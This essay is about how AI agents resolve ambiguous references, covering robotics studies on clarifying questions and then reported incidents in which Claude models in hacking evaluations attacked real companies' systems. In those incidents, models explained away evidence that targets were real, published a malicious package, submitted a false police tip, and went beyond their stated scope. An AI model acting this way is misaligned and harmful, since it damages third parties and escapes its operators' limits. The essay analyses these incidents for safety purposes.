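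The number of candidates also depends on what each party can see, because that affects their common ground. Common ground is what both parties take for granted and know that they both take for granted. If the red cup is behind a screen and only the agent can see it, the speaker cannot mean it, and the agent is missing one bit of information instead of 1.58. Yet in experiments that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, adults following instructions sometimes reached for an object that they knew the speaker couldn't see. A software agent can easily make the same mistake. If an administrator's dashboard shows two backups and the agent's listing shows twelve, "the old backup" probably means the older of the two on the dashboard.

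### Whether models notice the problem

Strawson pointed out in an earlier essay, "On Referring" (1950), that a speaker who says "the cup" normally assumes there is one. When there isn't, listeners tend to ask what the speaker means, or suggest that the speaker has misunderstood something, rather than answer "That's false". An agent sent to fetch a cup from a room without cups should respond in much the same way.

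Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether models question or decline instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. They generated 6,069 such instructions for 1,250 images from five robotics datasets. Some instructions mention an object that isn't there, such as a rubber duck. Others could refer to several objects, are impossible to carry out, or assume something false, such as an instruction to turn off a monitor that is already off. The models had to plan a robot's actions from the image and the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models, questioned or declined 39.0 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, did so for 16.5 per cent.

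Across the six models, the rate was 41.3 per cent when the object was missing but only 2.6 per cent when several objects fitted the description. Yeke and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-5.4 and found that the largest group was 964 cases in which it picked one of the possible targets. In another 430, it made up a target that was not in the picture. Raising the model's reasoning effort made it hold back less often, perhaps because more thinking produces more workarounds.

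The 2.6 per cent is not as bad as it looks. If someone asks for "the wooden block" and several would do, p × L is tiny and most people would just take one. The default prompt also didn't present holding back as an option. When Yeke and colleagues added examples and a policy on when to hold back, the robotics model's rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent. But the improvement is hard to interpret because every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a robot that never did anything would score 100 per cent.

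A test that mixes clear and ambiguous instructions avoids this problem. In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes and asked models whether each was ambiguous. They kept an instruction only if three annotators agreed on the answer, which probably made the test easier than real life. A model could score 52.5 per cent by calling every instruction ambiguous. Six of the ten existing models did worse than this, and the best reached 64 per cent.

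Most of the models tended strongly either to accept instructions or to treat them as unclear. Robin3D accepted 94 per cent of the clear instructions but detected only 7 per cent of the cases where several objects of the same type were present. LLaVA-Video detected 90 per cent of those cases but accepted only 21 per cent of the clear instructions. We can therefore learn little from a high detection rate unless we also know how often the model accepts clear instructions.

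Ding and colleagues then gave a general vision-language model better evidence, consisting of a map of the room from above and a close-up of each object that might be the target. The model was 66 per cent accurate with these images and 54 per cent accurate without them. Images should help, because "pick up the chair by the window" can be clear in one room and ambiguous in another. Training on examples from the benchmark helped much more. On a smaller set of test scenes, existing models then scored between 77 and 83 per cent, and the method with the map and close-ups scored about 85. So models can learn to notice ambiguity, but those tested had learned little of this from general training.

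A language model can receive evidence about the room as text instead of an image. In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), one model turned pictures of simulated tabletop tasks into a written record of objects, their attributes and their relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked up entries in the record before acting or asking a question. It detected 96 per cent of missing objects and 77 per cent of duplicates, but only 32 per cent of duplicates when it received the whole record at once. Duplicates, such as a second red block, were in its input both times, so it sometimes had the information and didn't use it, as Lepori and colleagues found with hidden grids.

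In both robot studies, duplicate objects were harder to notice than missing ones. Rana and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because a missing block makes the action impossible, while a second block still leaves the robot something to pick up. This is a problem for anyone relying on the environment to expose errors. A command to delete a backup fails if there is no backup, so the agent finds out, but if there are two, the command succeeds whichever one the agent chose.

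### Pointing, asking and looking

"Bring me that" contains almost no description, so nearly all the information has to come from somewhere else. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, tested such requests in a mock home where a robot had mapped 114 objects, which leaves about 6.8 bits to find if all are equally likely. The robot scored each object o by multiplying three probabilities:

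P(o) ∝ P₁(o) × P₂(o) × P₃(o)

P₁ depends on how well the object fits the words. P₃ depends on the angle between the object and the line from the speaker's eyes through the wrist, which approximates where the speaker is pointing. P₂ depends on the demonstrative. The experiment was in Japanese, which has one series of demonstratives for things near the speaker, another for things near the listener and a third for things far from both. The robot centred its search on the speaker's wrist for the first series and on its own position for the second. It therefore had to know where it was to use the second series, which is a practical case of Perry's point.

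The language model GPT-4o then received the five most likely objects and either chose one or asked the speaker a single question. The table shows how often the first choice was right in 30 requests of each kind. For comparison, a person took the robot's place.

| Request | Robot, no question | Robot, one question allowed | Person, no question | Person, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
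| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

Asking a question helped most when the request gave the least information. But people who couldn't ask questions still did better than the robot that could, perhaps because they also followed the speaker's gaze. The robot's questions were also often poor. GPT-4o repeatedly generated questions about what the object was used for, which don't help to tell two cups apart. When the speaker was out of sight, the robot located the voice with its microphones and turned round to see the gesture. Without that step, its overall success rate fell from 53 to 32 per cent.

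When the possible answers are few and known in advance, asking can recover nearly everything that a vague instruction leaves out. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm instructions such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when the speaker had an apple, a peach or an orange in mind. The robot asked which one, then completed the task in 82.7 per cent of trials, across 11 tasks with 20 trials each. Giving it the clear instruction from the start made almost no difference. The best rival system without dialogue, given clear instructions, succeeded in 79.1 per cent of trials, or eight fewer of the 220. The remaining failures were therefore probably mostly due to handling, since fitting a cube into a slot is difficult even when the robot knows which cube to use.

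Lin and colleagues first trained the robot's language model on 1,150 dialogues about these tasks. When they then trained the same model to move the arm, it completely lost the ability to resolve vague instructions by asking questions. Training that rewards only finished movements does not reinforce asking. To preserve the ability, they had to freeze the language model and train only the parts that produce movement.

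Sometimes the speaker doesn't know which object fits the instruction either. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot instructions such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" in places it had never seen. A language model kept a written list of what the robot had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still uncertain, and used the list to choose the next step. In the barrel task, the robot ruled out one candidate after a closer look, pulled tarpaulins off two others and read the signs underneath.

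The robot succeeded in 13 of 15 tasks. A version with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14, and one that treated the first match on its map as correct succeeded in 3. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task only once, so the difference between 13 and 14 is not meaningful, but the difference between 13 and 3 is large. On the nine laboratory tasks, the robot, which went and checked, succeeded in 7, while a system that described everything it saw in advance and then searched those descriptions succeeded in 2. Part of the reason, which Strawson's argument doesn't cover, is that advance descriptions have to be written before it is clear which details will matter, and they can't include a sign that is under a tarpaulin.

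### Questions in text and software

In a text conversation, there are no shared objects to see or point at, so clarifying questions matter more, but language models ask few of them. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models, and found that the models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, an earlier paper by Shaikh and others, suggests that posttraining is partly responsible, because training on people's preferences between answers reduced this kind of behaviour. A rater who compares single replies will often prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a guess.

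Coding agents are useful for measuring the effect of unclear instructions because tests can check their work. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real bug reports and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Interaction improved performance by up to 74 per cent over working from the vague report alone. But the models were poor at distinguishing vague reports from complete ones, so they didn't reliably ask questions when they needed to. A real customer may also know less than the simulated user, perhaps only that the date on the screen is wrong.

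A coding agent can often work out which thing an instruction refers to by looking instead of asking. If a disk holds twelve backups, "the old backup" leaves up to 3.6 bits of uncertainty about which one is meant, and a listing with dates may remove all of it. But if the administrator has promised to keep the oldest backup for the auditors, the listing won't show that, and the agent has to ask.

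## When the agent is wrong about which environment it is in

Checking a system before acting on it helps an agent only if the agent knows which system it is checking. The PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that a deletion would affect only a test copy. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models made a similar mistake with more serious results. The models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that should have stayed inside a simulation.

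Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Each prompt stated that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environments it was using, the machines did have internet access.

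Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how models behave when they encounter a real system by mistake, since most of the runs presumably never encountered one. Anthropic's second report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined the runs in more depth and added a fourth incident.

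### How each model read the evidence

In one challenge, the target was an invented company whose name matched the domain name of a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from the simulated target, so it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's website. In all four runs where this happened, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

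On the externalist view, the name in the prompt referred to the invented company, because the designers of the exercise introduced it as that company's name. The model got the name from them and may well have inherited its referent. It still attacked the wrong company, much as the gardener could promise to cut down the elm and then cut down the beech instead. A matching domain name misled the model, though such a match is normally good evidence of which company someone means.

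In another challenge, a document instructed a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. In its reasoning, it noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed the concern because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, although they were genuine, and because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. The date was correct, but a model cannot learn today's date from its training data. Fifteen real systems installed the package. When automated scanners began to install it, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

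The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Its target shut down automatically partway through the task, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and attacked them. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

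The replica hypothesis is worth a closer look because it can absorb any evidence. Let S be the hypothesis that the internet is simulated and R that it is real. For any evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E) / P(R | E) = P(S) / P(R) × P(E | S) / P(E | R)

Suppose an agent trusts its prompt enough to start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of S, and that each sign of a real connection is ten times as likely on the real internet as in an ordinary simulation. Two independent signs make the odds about even, and a third makes them about ten to one in favour of R. But a perfect replica would produce the same signs as the real internet, just as Strawson's duplicate room has the same scratches. The likelihood ratio would then always be 1, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 however long the agent investigated.

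Such reasoning starts from the wrong odds. Hardly anyone could build a replica of the whole internet, so that explanation was far less likely than an ordinary simulation. Anthropic suggests that one reason a model might favour it anyway is that many of its training environments are simulations, so it may tend to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

### The fourth incident

The first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

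This model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it never described the environment as simulated or questioned whether it had permission.

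In at least three of the four incidents, the model went looking elsewhere after losing its target or failing to get the flag from it. A person sent to fetch a cup from a room without cups would normally come back and ask. These agents had nobody to ask, and "the target" in practice came to mean whatever they could reach that looked most like one. A way to stop would probably have helped. When Anthropic replayed the third incident with a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, the research model used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

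### What changes when someone edits the evidence

The original incidents cannot show which model behaves best, because each model had a different task and the July report itself warned that they were not a controlled comparison. The September assessment adds something closer to an experiment. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed part of what they had just read, and recorded what they did next. For Opus 4.7, which had found the real company, the results were as follows:

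| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and operating, and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. When asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. The model could therefore work out that it lacked authorisation, but it almost never raised the question unprompted.

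In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic added signs of a real connection just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

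Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the original run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning. Part of the gap may instead reflect the prompt, which ruled out internet access. The original model had read it and the copies had not, so the original model had a legitimate reason to interpret the same evidence differently. But that does not excuse the replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real and carried on.

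In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced this to zero, so the real name does seem to have made it stop. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, the model would have a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If not, it might have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

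A weakness of replays is that the model continues a course of action already under way, so Anthropic also built simulated versions of the challenge that started from scratch, with no solution inside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The program that ran these tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere. Whenever a model did harm, it treated the infrastructure, or at least the people it was dealing with, as fake in its reasoning, which was correct in these simulations.

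### An example task on a live page

Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds, including a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It matters what the models had been asked to do, because these look at first like more cases of a supposed simulation turning out to be real.

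Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form, saying it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

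This is a better example of an unstated limit than of a mistaken environment, because nothing in the task, as Fortune describes it, was false. A person can write a sample letter without sending it, but the form on a live page has only a button to send, and an example tip becomes a real one once it is sent. The model did what it was asked to do, but the instructions left out that some pages are connected to people who will act on what they receive.

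In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it was meant to stop before submitting them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the forms were visa applications and that agents sent them to the live site after practice versions failed to load. If so, the real site took the place of a missing practice one, much as the real company did for Opus 4.7. But Anthropic has not named the site, and these details come from a minor outlet.

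### Operational error, misalignment or missing scope

In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* puts this view more bluntly: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Someone had made an operational error, and none of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection. But a false belief about the connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

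By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept going even where this could do harm. It also regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements. There is some reason to doubt those statements. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when told that no operator would read the answer. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it wrote, though Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive. If the model did represent the connection as real, its mistake was only partly about which environment it was in.

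Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, strengthen the case for misalignment. The internet connection in these tests was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 still took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers.

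The remaining explanation is that nobody had stated the full goal. None of the prompts in the four incidents named the systems in scope, and "find the flag" without limits arguably covers anything within reach. According to the July report, the models probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained what was in and out of scope. The replays support this for Opus 4.7, since a note prohibiting access ended the attack every time.

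The support is weaker for Mythos 5. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns had passed, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A limit stated at the start might work better, because it could keep the model from committing to an out-of-scope approach. But the simulated challenges did state a scope, and Mythos 5 went beyond it in most runs. Missing scope therefore seems to account for much of what Opus 4.7 did, and misalignment for more of what Mythos 5 did.

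### Contact without correction

These agents had contact with the world. Each worked for about 10 to 34 hours and received responses from real servers. They also knew what companies, registries and websites are. They were wrong about particular things, namely which company and which internet they were dealing with, and the consequences of acting in an environment are supposed to expose that kind of mistake.

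The agent's actions had real consequences, but the prompt had already led it to interpret them as part of an exercise. It took genuine certificates for staging and strangers' machines for other players' targets. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from its success either, because breaking into the wrong company looks much like breaking into the right one, just as deleting the wrong backup looks like deleting the right one. A simulator gives speaker and agent a common reference only while both know whether they are in it. Contact with the real environment did correct the research model once, through a company's name, but the replays suggest that this was partly luck.

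In several of the tests, plain statements in text worked better than indirect evidence, which is encouraging for anyone who has to specify a goal in words. Anthropic had already responded to the incidents with new guidance on writing prompts before it published these tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

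The difference between a claim and an instruction matters because a claim can be false. If an agent trusts the claim that it has no internet access and then finds a website, it has to explain the website away, and the obvious explanation is that the website is part of a simulation. If the agent is instead instructed not to access the internet, finding the website doesn't contradict anything it was told, so it can treat the website as a reason to stop.

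Even the instruction leaves a gap, since an agent convinced that it is inside a replica could argue that it is not accessing the internet. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A list of permitted machines leaves less room for argument, because the agent can check a machine against the list without deciding whether the rest of the world is real. The list would have to give network addresses, though, because Opus 4.7 would have gone to the same website if it had been given a list of company names.
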